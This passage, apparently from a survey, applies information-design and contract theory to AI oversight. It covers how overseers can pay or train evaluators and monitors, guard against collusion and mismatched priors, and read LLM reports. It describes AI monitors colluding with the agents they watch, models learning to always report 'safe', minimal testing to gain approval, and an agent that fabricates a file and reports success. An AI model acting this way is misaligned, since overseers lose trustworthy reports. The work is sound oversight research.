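The evaluator in that example can only choose between two tests. Youmbi Fotso, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, let it choose any test in secret, and give AI auditors as one application. The result reaches the overseer unaltered, but pay can depend only on what the overseer then does. If a test can be bought at all, and payments are unrestricted, the lowest expected payment is

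$$\text{outside option} + \text{cost of the test} - \text{evaluator's own benefit from the outcome,}$$

where the outside option is what the evaluator could earn elsewhere.

There are many tests that no bonus can get an evaluator to run. Suppose the evaluator in the running example cares only about money, and more informative tests cost more. If 90% of approved systems were safe, the evaluator could switch to a slightly less accurate test that led to the same number of approvals, which would lower its costs without changing its pay. It would keep switching until only 50% of approved systems were safe, where the overseer gains nothing from approving them. So whatever the bonus, the overseer is right 70% of the time, the same as without a test.

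An evaluator with its own stake in correct decisions can have reason to test even if its pay is flat. Suppose its reputation gains 22 from each correct decision, and testing costs 10 times the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. With flat pay, its best test leaves the overseer's belief in safety at about 0.9 or 0.1, so about 90% of decisions are correct. If the evaluator could earn 20 elsewhere, the overseer has to pay it about 3 (20, plus 2.9 for the test, minus 19.8 in reputation). An evaluator with half that stake would choose beliefs of about 0.75 and 0.25 and need about 12, so the overseer would pay four times as much for a worse test. Bonuses for approvals or rejections could move both beliefs up or down, but could not widen the gap between their odds. An overseer should therefore look at what an evaluator stands to lose from a mistake before negotiating its fee.

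Training has an advantage over pay, because developers can reward a model for correct answers on cases where they already know the truth. A model's tool calls and computing time can also leave records, so its choice of test is easier to observe. But if the reward depends only on a judge's reaction, and longer investigations lower the reward, then by the argument above training would favour doing just enough testing to get approval. None of the papers on contracts discussed here tests whether training rewards can replace pay.

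### When the reporter can pay for silence

These contracts assume that the reporter and the intermediary make no side deals with each other. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, shows how much such deals can matter. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a supervisor inspects a sample. The employer sees only the supervisor's report. Without side deals, a fixed salary makes the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and the employer can base the worker's pay on the report.

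If side payments are possible, a worker who would lose money over a bad report can offer the supervisor part of that money to hide the faults. Cutting the supervisor's pay for bad reports makes this worse, because both of them then gain from a false report. In this example, the supervisor becomes useless to the employer. Tirole cites studies of French state organisations by the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen usually sided with their employees.

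In the 1986 version of the model, the supervisor finds either proof or nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it, so the employer can safely pay for proof. Suppose a monitor in the running example finds proof of danger in 90% of unsafe systems and no safe ones. If the monitor reports honestly, the overseer rejects the 63 in every hundred systems that have proof against them, approves the other 37, and is right 93% of the time.

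The developer gains 1 from each approval, so it would pay the monitor up to 1 to suppress a piece of proof. The overseer must therefore pay the monitor at least 1 for each piece it reports. If the reward were smaller, the developer could outbid the overseer, and the monitor would report nothing, no matter what it found. An overseer who expected this would reject every system and be right only 70% of the time.

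The reward costs the overseer up to 63 per hundred systems. The overseer can recover this by lowering the monitor's fixed salary, but only if the monitor doesn't mind an uncertain income, and the supervisor in Tirole's model does mind. Making bribery harder may be cheaper. Tirole expects most bribes to be favours instead of money, and argues that long relationships make such deals easier to enforce. Regularly changing evaluators could therefore reduce the reward needed. A penalty that lowers the developer's profit from an unsafe approval could also reduce it.

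A developer might also pay the monitor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extend Tirole's model to this case and find that preventing it requires a larger gap between the pay for evidence and the pay for an empty report. In the example, suppose an inspection costs the monitor 0.1 and the developer doesn't yet know whether its system is safe. If the monitor doesn't look, the developer gains 0.63 on average and the monitor saves 0.1. The reward for proof must then be at least 0.73/0.63, or about 1.16.

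These rewards are safe only if the monitor can't fabricate proof. Otherwise it could earn them by falsely accusing developers of safe systems, or demand money from those developers in return for not accusing them.

AI systems can collude without money. If training rewards both an agent and its monitor when the agent completes a task, the shared reward acts as a bribe, because the monitor loses it by raising a flag. To counter this, the monitor's reward for a confirmed problem would have to exceed what it loses from the unfinished task. The designer can calculate that amount when they set both rewards. This is harder if the monitor favours the agent for another reason, such as being a copy of the same model, because nobody then knows how large the reward has to be.

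### A fixed rule for some cases and discretion for the rest

An overseer can also commit, and may do better by committing only partly. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, studies an overseer who follows a fixed rule with some probability and otherwise does what seems best after reading the report. For example, an automated system could apply the rule, and a human reviewer could decide the other cases. The reporter doesn't know which will apply.

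Suppose the overseer chooses a level of deployment between 0 and 1, and the reporter always wants a higher level. Half the time, the fixed rule sets the level to 0 after the message "unsafe" and to 1 after "safe". The rest of the time, the overseer sets the level equal to its belief that the system is safe, which is $q_U$ after "unsafe" and $q_S$ after "safe".

The reporter gains the same amount from deployment whether or not the system is safe. If one message led to more deployment than the other, every reporter would therefore send it. Both messages can be in use only if they lead to the same average level:

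$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q_S, \quad\text{so}\quad q_U - q_S = 1.$$

Beliefs lie between 0 and 1, so $q_U$ must be 1 and $q_S$ must be 0. The reports reveal the state completely, but with the labels reversed, since reporters with safe systems send "unsafe" and those with unsafe systems send "safe". The rule penalizes sending "unsafe", and only an overseer who takes that word as proof of safety when free to choose can make up for the penalty.

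Iakovlev's result assumes away one other equilibrium, in which every reporter says "safe". The message then carries no information, and no reporter gains by switching to "unsafe", provided the overseer would take "unsafe" at face value. Iakovlev acknowledges that no mechanism of this kind can rule out such an outcome, but excludes it partly because experiments suggest that people tend to avoid it.

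#### What the information costs

In this example, the overseer gives up more to get the information than the information is worth. Suppose its loss is the squared difference between the level it chooses and the right one (1 for a safe system and 0 for an unsafe one). It loses nothing when it has discretion, but when the rule applies, it does exactly the wrong thing and loses 1. Its average loss is 0.5, compared with 0.21 if it ignored the reporter and always chose 0.3.

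A milder rule reduces this problem. A rule that applies 90% of the time has to favour the message "safe" by only one ninth of the full range to keep both messages in use. But even then, an overseer with this loss function can't get its loss below 0.21 if the reporter's gain is proportional to the level of deployment. The overseer can do better if the reporter dislikes risk. For example, suppose the reporter values a level $a$ at $\sqrt{a}$. For systems that the reports reveal to be safe, the rule could set a level of 2/3 with probability 0.6 and no deployment otherwise. For those revealed to be unsafe, it could always set a level of about 0.24. The reporter finds the gamble and the fixed level about equally attractive, while the overseer prefers the gamble for safe systems. As discretion becomes rare, the overseer's loss falls towards 0.18.

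Under the original all-or-nothing rule, reports become less informative if discretion applies more than half the time, and only the uninformative outcome remains if it applies less than half the time. Iakovlev shows that with three types of reporter, any mechanism that allows full revelation also allows a less informative equilibrium.

This remedy is unlikely to carry over to a model that learns by trial and error. If the model starts by using words normally and the overseer believes it, "safe" earns the model 1 and "unsafe" earns it nothing. Training then pushes it towards always saying "safe", which is the outcome that Iakovlev's assumption excludes. An overseer would have to start from the reversed labels and keep the model using them, even though both messages earn the same reward and so training doesn't favour the informative pattern.

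### Releasing context after the report

A reporter's incentives also depend on what it knows when it reports. In Sinchaisri and Wang's model, an AI assistant relays reports between two workers. Each worker's local conditions call for it to either increase or decrease its activity. The workers report these conditions and then choose how far to adjust. The assistant has a forecast that determines how large the adjustment should be.

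Suppose the right size of adjustment could be anything from 0 to 2, and the assistant will reveal only whether it is in the lower or the upper half. The workers then expect it to be 0.5 after a low forecast and 1.5 after a high one. Some workers are cautious and want an adjustment 1 smaller than the firm wants. A cautious worker therefore wants −0.5 after a low forecast, which is in the wrong direction, and 0.5 after a high one, which is in the right direction.

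A truthful report moves the other worker in the right direction by an amount proportional to the forecast. Its value to a cautious worker is therefore proportional to 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 after a low forecast and 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 after a high one. If the assistant announces a low forecast before the workers report, a cautious worker misreports its conditions. If the assistant waits until after they report, the cautious worker reports truthfully because the average value is 0.25. The workers still have the forecast when they choose their adjustments. Releasing the forecast after the reports keeps them truthful as long as cautious workers want adjustments smaller by no more than 1.25, compared with 0.5 if it is released before.

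Early information also affects whether workers reveal their preferences. When they expect a large adjustment, cautious workers gain by pretending to be bold, because this makes the other worker respond more strongly. In one example, workers reveal their preferences only if the expected adjustment is at most 1.2. The assistant can keep workers revealing their preferences by announcing the exact forecast unless it falls between about 1.10 and 1.30, when it gives only that range. The firm benefits from this only if coordination between the workers matters little. If coordination matters more, the firm prefers exact forecasts, with workers reporting only their local conditions.

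The gains from this kind of design can be small. In one of Sinchaisri and Wang's numerical cases, announcing every forecast in advance reduces the firm's loss by 3.3%, and choosing the best announcement policy reduces it by only another 0.07%. In a case with strong coordination and more disagreement, adding some extra context after the reports reduces the loss by about 2%. The analysis of delayed release assumes that cautious and bold workers are equally common and requires decisions that can wait for the forecast.

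Timing may be the easiest of these remedies to apply to AI reporters, because it doesn't depend on finding the right payment or training reward. An operator who controls a model's input can withhold other agents' results, or the overall test score, until the model has submitted its report. This works only if the model can't learn them another way, such as through shared files or memory from earlier cases. The operator also has to prevent the model from revising its report after seeing the withheld information, since otherwise the model is in the same position as a worker who heard the forecast first.

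## Checking whether the parties share a prior

In almost every calculation so far, the overseer and the intermediary both start by believing that 30% of systems are safe. This is the common-prior assumption. It lets the intermediary predict what the overseer will believe after each signal, and therefore how many unsafe systems it can add to the approved pile. The models usually also assume that the shared belief is correct, so an overseer who follows the signals is right as often as it expects to be. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, call the common-prior assumption a barrier to using such models in practice. A real designer is unlikely to know the true distribution of states, and even one who does can't be sure the other parties share its beliefs.

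It is not obvious what a learned system's prior is. It could be the mix of cases in the training data, the probability the system states when asked, or the belief its decisions imply, and these can disagree. Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe systems gives a new system a 70% chance of being safe. If that score is right for the training mix, the evidence favours safety by 7 to 3. But if unsafe systems outnumber safe ones by 7 to 3 among real systems, the two ratios cancel and the chance of safety is only 50%.

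A model might also give 30% as the share of systems that are safe but act as if the share were 25%. Suppose its threshold is 0.5, and it accepts a pile containing every safe system only if the pile includes at most a third of the unsafe ones. At that threshold, the limit equals the prior odds of safety, so a limit of a third implies a prior of 0.25. But a prior of 0.3 with a threshold of 0.56 would produce the same behaviour, so this kind of decision alone can't distinguish a lower prior from a higher threshold. The overseer's approvals depend on the implied belief, but whether they are correct depends on the true share of safe systems.

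### Two failures in the running example

Suppose the intermediary uses its best rule, which recommends every safe system and three in seven unsafe ones, but the overseer starts at 0.25 instead of 0.3. After "approve", the overseer's belief is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 3/7} \approx 0.44.$$

This is below the overseer's threshold, so approvals drop from 60% to zero. If 30% of systems really are safe, the overseer is right 70% of the time with or without the mismatch, so the mismatch hurts only the intermediary.

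In other chains, the same mismatch hurts the overseer. For example, if the strict last reviewer started with a prior of 0.25, its belief would reach only 0.76, below its threshold of 0.8. It would then erase the reports, and accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 70%.

Suppose the overseer and the intermediary both believe that 30% of systems are safe, but the true rate is 20%. The overseer follows every recommendation and approves 0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7, or about 54%, of systems. It thinks half of the approved systems are unsafe, but 63% are. It is right 66% of the time, compared with 80% if it had rejected everything. An overseer can always ignore a report, but with the wrong prior it doesn't know when it should. A check on commitment would find nothing wrong, because the intermediary kept to a rule that the overseer knew.

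### When the parties know they disagree

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study parties who know each other's priors and agree to disagree. Both parties consider every state possible, and both know how likely each test result is in each state. Anyone who knows one party's posterior can then work out the other's without knowing what the test was. With two states, the overseer's belief $q_O$ and the intermediary's belief $q_I$ satisfy

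$$\frac{q_O}{1-q_O} = \frac{q_I}{1-q_I} \times \frac{p_O/(1-p_O)}{p_I/(1-p_I)},$$

where $p_O$ and $p_I$ are their priors. If the overseer starts at 0.25 and the intermediary at 0.3, the last factor is 7/9. An intermediary who believes 0.5 after "approve" can therefore calculate that the overseer's odds are 7/9, which is the belief of 0.44 from the first failure.

To raise the overseer's belief to 0.5, the report must raise the intermediary's own belief to 9/16, or about 0.56. Concavification works as before, except that the step in the intermediary's graph moves from 0.5 to 0.56. The best rule now recommends every safe system and a third of the unsafe ones, so the overseer approves 53.3% of systems.

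If the true rate is 30%, this overseer is right about 77% of the time, compared with 70% for one whose prior is correct, because its pessimism forces the intermediary to send it a more accurate report. An overseer who starts at 0.35 is right only 62% of the time, because the intermediary can add 54% of the unsafe systems.

#### How disagreement creates room to persuade

Different priors can give the intermediary a reason to inform the overseer when it would otherwise have none. In the earlier case, the overseer sets the level of deployment equal to its belief, and the intermediary gains in proportion to that level. If they share a prior, the intermediary is indifferent about how much it reveals. If the overseer's prior is 0.25 and the intermediary's is 0.3, the intermediary expects full disclosure to raise the average level from 0.25 to 0.3, so it reveals everything. If the overseer's prior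 is instead 0.35, the intermediary expects disclosure to lower the average level, so it reveals nothing.

With three or more states, a sender can usually gain even when the overseer is already too optimistic. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new policy. The bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit the bureaucrat expects from the policy, which could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, and the bureaucrat gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The bureaucrat therefore starts with an effort of 1.7, while the politician thinks the policy is worth only 1.1 on average.

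The politician expects a pilot study that reveals the exact benefit to reduce average effort to 1.1, but can instead run one that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. Effort falls to 1.5 if it is, and otherwise rises to 1.83, because the bureaucrat considers a benefit of 2 five times as likely as a benefit of 1. The politician puts the chance of that increase at 90% and so expects average effort to rise to 1.8, while the bureaucrat puts it at only 60% and expects no change on average. If they shared a prior, no study could raise the effort that the politician expects.

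Alonso and Câmara prove that a sender gains from some test for almost every pair of priors, even if the parties' interests are directly opposed. The result requires at least three states, an overseer whose action depends smoothly on the value it expects, and a sender whose payoff varies smoothly with that action. It therefore doesn't cover a yes-or-no decision with a sharp threshold.

The pilot study in the example is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish the worst case from the best. Alonso and Câmara suspect similar omissions in real trials. Some US police departments that tested body cameras let every officer watch the footage before writing a report, so the trials couldn't show how much watching it influenced the reports. The designers could have tested this at no extra cost.

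An overseer can look for this kind of design by asking the developer to forecast a test's results and comparing that forecast with its own. If the developer would gain nothing from testing under a common prior, its best test is always one where it thinks favourable results are more likely than the overseer does. Forecasts can also differ because the developer has evidence the overseer lacks. Alonso and Câmara rule this out by assuming that the sender has no private information, but a real overseer should ask the developer whether it has such evidence.

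### Designing for the worst prior

An intermediary that does not know the overseer's prior, but has a probability distribution over it, can treat the problem like uncertainty about the overseer's threshold. However, finding the best rule is computationally intractable when there are many states, according to work cited in *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2025).

Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, studies a sender who knows only a set of possible priors and wants the highest payoff it can guarantee across all of them. With two states, the lowest prior is the worst for the sender whatever rule it uses, so the sender designs for that prior. If the lowest prior is $p_{\min}$ and the overseer's threshold is $c$, the largest share of unsafe systems it can recommend is

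$$y = \frac{p_{\min}}{1-p_{\min}} \times \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

Suppose the overseer's prior in the running example could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. The formula gives $y = 1/3$, so the intermediary has to reduce the share of unsafe systems it recommends from 42.9% to 33.3%. This safety margin of 9.5 percentage points keeps "approve" effective over the whole range. The table assumes the true rate is 30%.

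| Overseer's prior | Belief after "approve", usual rule | Approvals, usual rule | Belief after "approve", with margin | Approvals, with margin | Best approvals if prior known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0% | 0.50 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.56 | 53.3% | 60% |
| 0.35 | 0.56 | 60% | 0.62 | 53.3% | 67.7% |

The intermediary guarantees itself 53.3 approvals per hundred systems, up to 14.4 fewer than it could have gained by knowing the prior. The overseer benefits because its accuracy is about 77% at every prior in the table.

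The margin also partly protects the overseer against a wrong base rate. At least half of the approved systems are safe as long as the true rate is 25% or more. If the true rate is 20%, 57% of the approved systems are unsafe, and the intermediary would have to lower $y$ to $1/4$ to bring that share down to half.

With more than two states, the worst prior can depend on the rule. In one of Kosterina's examples, the state is 0, 1 or 2, and the overseer approves if it expects the state to be at least 1.6 on average. The overseer assigns probability one half to 2 and the other half either all to 1 or all to 0, but the sender doesn't know which. The sender can convince both types with a single "approve" signal by sending it every time the state is 2, two thirds of the time when it is 1, and a quarter of the time when it is 0. The sender spreads its recommendations across both low states because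 sending the signal more often in either one would fail to convince one type of overseer.

A sender that is sufficiently ignorant of the overseer's prior may therefore recommend even the worst systems some of the time. In Kosterina's model, the overseer still prefers such a sender to one that knows the prior exactly. But making an ignorant sender more ignorant can leave both parties worse off.

#### An overseer with private evidence

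Hu and Weng (2021) and Dworczak and Pavan (2022) apply worst-case reasoning to an overseer who may have evidence that the sender can't see. Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023), in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, describe a two-step version of this approach. The sender first finds the rules with the highest guaranteed payoff, then chooses whichever of these does best under its own conjecture.

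In the running example, even slight private evidence can make the usual rule fail. Suppose the overseer has a test that identifies 1% of safe systems and finds nothing otherwise. Of the 60 systems marked "approve", the test identifies 0.3 as safe on average. Only 29.7 of the other 59.7 are safe, which is just under half, so the overseer rejects them, and approvals fall from 60 per hundred systems to 0.3.

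Full disclosure guarantees the intermediary 30 approvals. No rule can guarantee more, because the private evidence might reveal every state. An intermediary that protects itself against any possible evidence therefore gives up half of its approvals, and the overseer is right every time. The loss is smaller if the evidence is known to be weak. Gradwohl and colleagues report that in Hu and Weng's model, the sender's payoff approaches its usual level as the private evidence becomes uninformative.

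Li and Lin object that a worst-case rule can be arbitrarily bad for the sender if the actual prior isn't the worst one. The size of the loss depends on the range of possible priors. For overseer priors from 0.25 to 0.35, the loss is moderate, but if the prior could be as low as 0.05, the intermediary would get only about 34 approvals.

### Inferring the prior from past decisions

Past decisions can narrow the range. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors sought as many convictions as possible, half of those convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20% of all defendants were guilty. If they sought as many acquittals as possible, everyone convicted and half of those acquitted were guilty, so the share was 70%.

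The same reasoning applied to a record of 60% approvals puts the share of safe systems between 30% and 80%. With a threshold of 0.5, the range is always 50 points wide, whatever the approval rate. An approval record is therefore a poor substitute for an audit, but it gives the intermediary a useful lower limit on that share. An intermediary that designs for a prior of 0.3 is certain to get at least the recorded 60% approval rate. This assumes that the earlier overseers had the same preferences as the current one, knew the true rate, and responded to their reports correctly.

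The guarantee fails when the decision is yes-or-no and there are three or more states. Suppose systems can be hazardous, flawed or safe, and that the overseer loses 2 by approving a hazardous one, loses 1 by approving a flawed one and gains 1 by approving a safe one. Past overseers approved half of all systems. One explanation is that half of the systems were hazardous, a quarter flawed and a quarter safe. The best rule would then recommend all the flawed and safe systems, and the overseer would just break even by approving them.

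Another explanation is that none were hazardous, three quarters were flawed and a quarter were safe. This population is better, but the same rule would fail completely because flawed systems would outnumber safe ones by three to one among the recommended systems. Rosenthal proves that in such cases no rule is guaranteed to match the past approval rate, unless that rate was 0% or 100%. One remedy is to learn how common each kind of unacceptable system is, so an audit should record the type of each failure as well as the number of failures.

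### Learning the prior while reporting

An intermediary that sends many reports can learn the overseer's prior from its responses. In Li and Lin's method, the intermediary guesses a prior and uses a rule that would leave an overseer with that prior indifferent between approving and rejecting after an "approve" report. If the overseer approves, its prior is at least as high as the guess; otherwise, it is lower. In the running example, the intermediary could start with 0.3, then try 0.275 after a rejection or 0.325 after an approval. Ten guesses would narrow a range of ten percentage points to about a hundredth of a point.

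Li and Lin measure regret, the total payoff lost compared with using the best rule from the start. Over $T$ cases, regret grows in proportion to $\log T$ in general, and only to $\log\log T$ if the overseer has two options and the sender always prefers the same one. Learning the prior by counting safe and unsafe cases leads to regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$. Increasing $T$ from 100 to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by ten but only doubles $\log T$.

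The yes-or-no case is faster because recommending slightly too many unsafe systems loses every approval, while recommending slightly too few loses only a few. After a rough search, the method raises the share of unsafe systems it recommends in small steps until the overseer refuses. It then returns to the last share the overseer accepted and repeats with smaller steps, until the remaining range is no wider than $1/T$.

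These guarantees require that the overseer's prior equal the true rate and that each case have a new overseer who considers only that case. A permanent overseer in the running example could refuse piles that are exactly half safe without losing accuracy, because accepting and refusing are equally likely to be right. If this convinced the intermediary that the overseer's prior was 0.25, the overseer's accuracy would rise from 70% to 77%. Li and Lin leave open whether a sender can still learn quickly from an overseer who behaves strategically.

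### Doing without a prior

Li and Lin assume that the share of safe systems stays fixed while the intermediary learns. Camara and colleagues make no assumption about how states arise. In their example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug and a regulator decides whether to approve it. Both eventually learn the drug's true quality, even if the regulator rejected it.

The company uses past results to forecast the quality of the next drug and treats the forecast as the prior. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 30% of the drugs given a 30% chance of being good turn out to be good. The company also leaves a margin $\varepsilon$ so that its rule works even if the regulator's response is only nearly optimal. The rule depends on the record of drug quality, not on the regulator's decisions, so the regulator can't gain by pretending to be strict.

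The model replaces the shared prior with the assumption that the regulator has low counterfactual internal regret. In hindsight, the regulator couldn't have gained much by consistently replacing one response with another, such as rejecting whenever it had approved. The measure of regret also accounts for any information that the regulator's behaviour under other trial designs would have revealed. Otherwise, a well-informed regulator could satisfy this assumption while using its information only when it liked the company's choice of trial.

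If the regulator knows no more than the company, the company's average loss compared with the best fixed trial in hindsight is at most

$$O(\varepsilon) + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(O(R) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{n\,\delta^{1-n}}{T^{1/4}}\right) + O(\sqrt{\delta})\right),$$

where $R$ is the regulator's regret, $n$ is the number of states, $T$ is the number of drugs and $\delta$ is the spacing between possible forecasts. (The symbols $O$ and $\tilde{O}$ hide constants, and the second also hides logarithms.) If $R$ tends to zero, the company can make the whole bound tend to zero.

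The drawback is that the bound shrinks slowly. With two states and negligible regret, the best choices of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make it shrink like $T^{-1/24}$, so halving it would take about 17 million times as many cases. Actual losses may be much smaller than the bound. If the regulator may know more than the company, there is an extra loss that never disappears, equal to the gap between the best payoff the company can guarantee and the best it could get if the regulator's extra information happened to suit it. In the running example, these payoffs are 30 and 60 approvals.

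Overseers of AI systems would struggle to meet the requirement that the truth be revealed after every case, including rejections. Where it is revealed, learning corrects the second failure above. An overseer who sees that 63% of the systems it approved were unsafe will stop following the recommendations.

### Checks on a real chain

Someone setting up a reporting chain should ask both parties for their priors before any test begins, because later answers will already reflect the results. They should also ask how often each party expects to see "approve". Under the usual rule, a party with prior $p$ should expect it in a fraction $3/7 + 4p/7$ of cases. A party that gives a prior of 0.3 but forecasts 55% has contradicted itself, because 55% implies a prior of about 0.21, though it may have misunderstood the rule. A neutral party should collect the answers, since an intermediary that learns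 the overseer's prior no longer needs a safety margin.

If the overseer or a reviewer is a learned system, a tester needs to check its stated prior against its behaviour. The tester can give it piles of known composition, state the payoffs, and find the point where it switches from approval to rejection, as in Li and Lin's search. Repeating the test with different payoffs helps to separate the system's prior from its caution. The tester can then compare the result with the stated prior and with the mix of cases in the training data.

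An audit of the base rate should sample from all systems, including rejected ones. With 64 systems, the standard error is about five percentage points, which is enough to tell 20% from 30% most of the time. Reducing it to 2.5 points, so that 25% and 30% are two standard errors apart, takes about 340 systems.

If only approved systems can be audited, the approval rate helps to show whether the base rate is lower than assumed or the intermediary broke its rule. Suppose 37% of approved systems turn out to be safe. If the approval rate is 54%, the intermediary probably kept to its rule of recommending 43% of unsafe systems, but only 20% of all systems are safe, rather than the assumed 30%. If the approval rate is 81%, the base rate could still be 30%, with the intermediary recommending 73% of unsafe systems. This works only if every safe system is recommended, because the approval rate multiplied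 by the safe share of approved systems then equals the base rate.

These numbers need recalculating after every model update, because an update can change the share of safe systems and the overseer's prior may also shift with what it knows about the previous version. Suppose the successor to a safe system is safe 47.5% of the time and the successor to an unsafe one 22.5% of the time, so that the overall share of safe systems stays at 30%. After an unsafe predecessor, the usual "approve" signal raises the probability of safety to only 0.40 for an overseer who knows this history, so it rejects. Overall approvals fall from 60% to 21%. An intermediary that adjusts its rule to each predecessor can restore approvals to 60%.

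Iyer and colleagues show that a rule that ignores history can come close to the best payoff if the overseer's information about the past is old enough. An overseer who has just read the previous version's results has recent information and so doesn't meet this condition. Until an audit of the new version is large enough, the overseer can treat the base rate as a range and require a rule that would be acceptable at the low end of that range.

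## Testing how language models send and read reports

The predictions so far describe parties who understand the game and pursue their own payoffs. Language models don't reliably do either. In experiments, they usually reveal more than a strategic reporter would, but they also drop caveats they have no motive to drop.

### Reporters that reveal too much

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the reporter in the Crawford–Sobel game, where the reporter wants a level slightly above the true score. Each model saw the score, its own bias and both parties' payoffs, then wrote one message. The researchers used five biases and 200 scores per condition, and logged 39,569 calls. A statistical program called a decoder took the overseer's place and estimated the score from each message, after learning how to do so from other messages in the same condition.

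The table measures information on a scale from 0, where the message reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies which of 20 equal bands contains the score.

| Bias | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
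| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The last column leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.)

The models mostly reported the true score plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they reported were within 0.002 of that sum. An overseer who knows this can subtract the bias and recover the score. At a bias of 0.12, the overseer then loses nothing and the reporter loses 0.0144. If the overseer took the number at face value instead, the result would be the reporter's ideal level, and the overseer would lose about 0.014. That is still less than the 0.035 the overseer would lose with strategic reporters in the most informative equilibrium.

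The models behaved almost identically whether the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty. But when the researchers told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often gave the strategic answer by stating a correct interval. Depending on the bias, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The other four models never stated a correct interval.

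The reasoning models may have remembered the standard formula instead of deriving it. To check this, the researchers told them to use an interval count that no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode this instruction and stated a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2%.

Revealing the score also served the models' own interests in this experiment, because the decoder had already adjusted to each model's habits. At a bias of 0.12, the reporter's loss would be 0.050 under the equilibrium rule, compared with 0.014 for stating the score plus the bias. Telling the models the number of intervals raised their own losses in 29 of 32 cases. The experiment therefore can't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits them, as it does the intermediary in the running example.

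A model that reports a number accurately may still misreport its own work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests whether agents report failure when their environment is deliberately faulty. In the paper's example, an agent fabricates a file it should have downloaded and then reports success.

### How a reading rule can lose the message

The decoder originally read the first number in each message and fitted one straight line to map those numbers to the true scores. This worked while the models sent bare numbers. Once the models had the number of intervals, they mixed formats. The decoder read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and treated both as points on the same scale.

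At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated exact intervals from the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the decoder detected only two intervals and gave the messages an information score of 0.17. Hasani Balyani and colleagues then wrote a separate decoding rule for each message format, including one that converted a stated interval to its midpoint. With these rules, the decoder detected six intervals and gave the same messages a score of 0.54, slightly above the equilibrium value.

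They also found two other faults. A decoder that used only sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, couldn't recover the value of a written number, so almost complete disclosure looked like almost none. The program that counted intervals also had an error that prevented it from finding more than two, whatever the data.

An intermediary that reads reports this way removes information by accident. An overseer who sees only its output might replace a good reporter when the reading rule is at fault. The original analysis was internally consistent, so none of its checks exposed the problem. The researchers found it by searching the raw messages for stated intervals and comparing them with the correct ones, without fitting a model. An overseer can run the same kind of check if the chain keeps the original reports.

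### Persuasion with and without commitment

The sender does not commit to a rule in the Crawford–Sobel game. Four other studies start from Bayesian persuasion, but in two of them nothing binds the sender to a rule either. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses recommendation letters, court cases and police patrols. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) has models argue for claims taken mostly from online debates. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model tries to get another to accept a proposal. Lin and colleagues, whose three-part account of commitment was discussed earlier, have models solve persuasion and bargaining problems.

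| Study | Source of commitment | Who plays the overseer | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The overseer's prompt includes key parts of the sender's prompt | A language model | How often the sender lies or is honest, and what each side could gain by changing strategy |
| Cheng and You | No announced rule; the sender sees the state before it writes | A language model, usually Llama 3.1 8B | Change in the overseer's stance on a seven-point scale |
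| He and colleagues | The sender describes its own lying rate, but nothing enforces it | Five language models; 25 AI researchers also compared messages | Share of proposals accepted |
| Lin and colleagues | The rules of the game | A language model prompted to be rational and self-interested | Payoffs, compared with theoretical solutions |

In the recommendation-letter game, a third of the students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, so the professor's best rule in theory is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. Li and colleagues' models, which learned by searching for better prompts, approached this kind of rule by describing the strong students and some of the weak ones as strong.

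Removing the commitment step hardly changed how often the sender lied. Theory predicts that the employer would ignore the letters in a single encounter without commitment. The researchers suggest that a sender who meets many receivers protects its reputation. Their result therefore doesn't show that revealing the prompt made the letters credible. When the same receiver stayed for several rounds and could remember earlier ones, the sender lied more at first, then cut back after the receiver began to retaliate.

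He et al. replace commitment with a statement in the message itself. In their car-sale example, the seller tells the buyer to assume that a seller with a bad car lies 80% of the time. Over 1,000 scenarios, messages that combined such a statement with an explicit calculation succeeded 98% of the time in persuading a model that knew the theory, compared with 38% for conventional rhetoric. But a seller can announce whatever lying rate is most persuasive, so a buyer who believes the announced rate is no better protected than under cheap talk.

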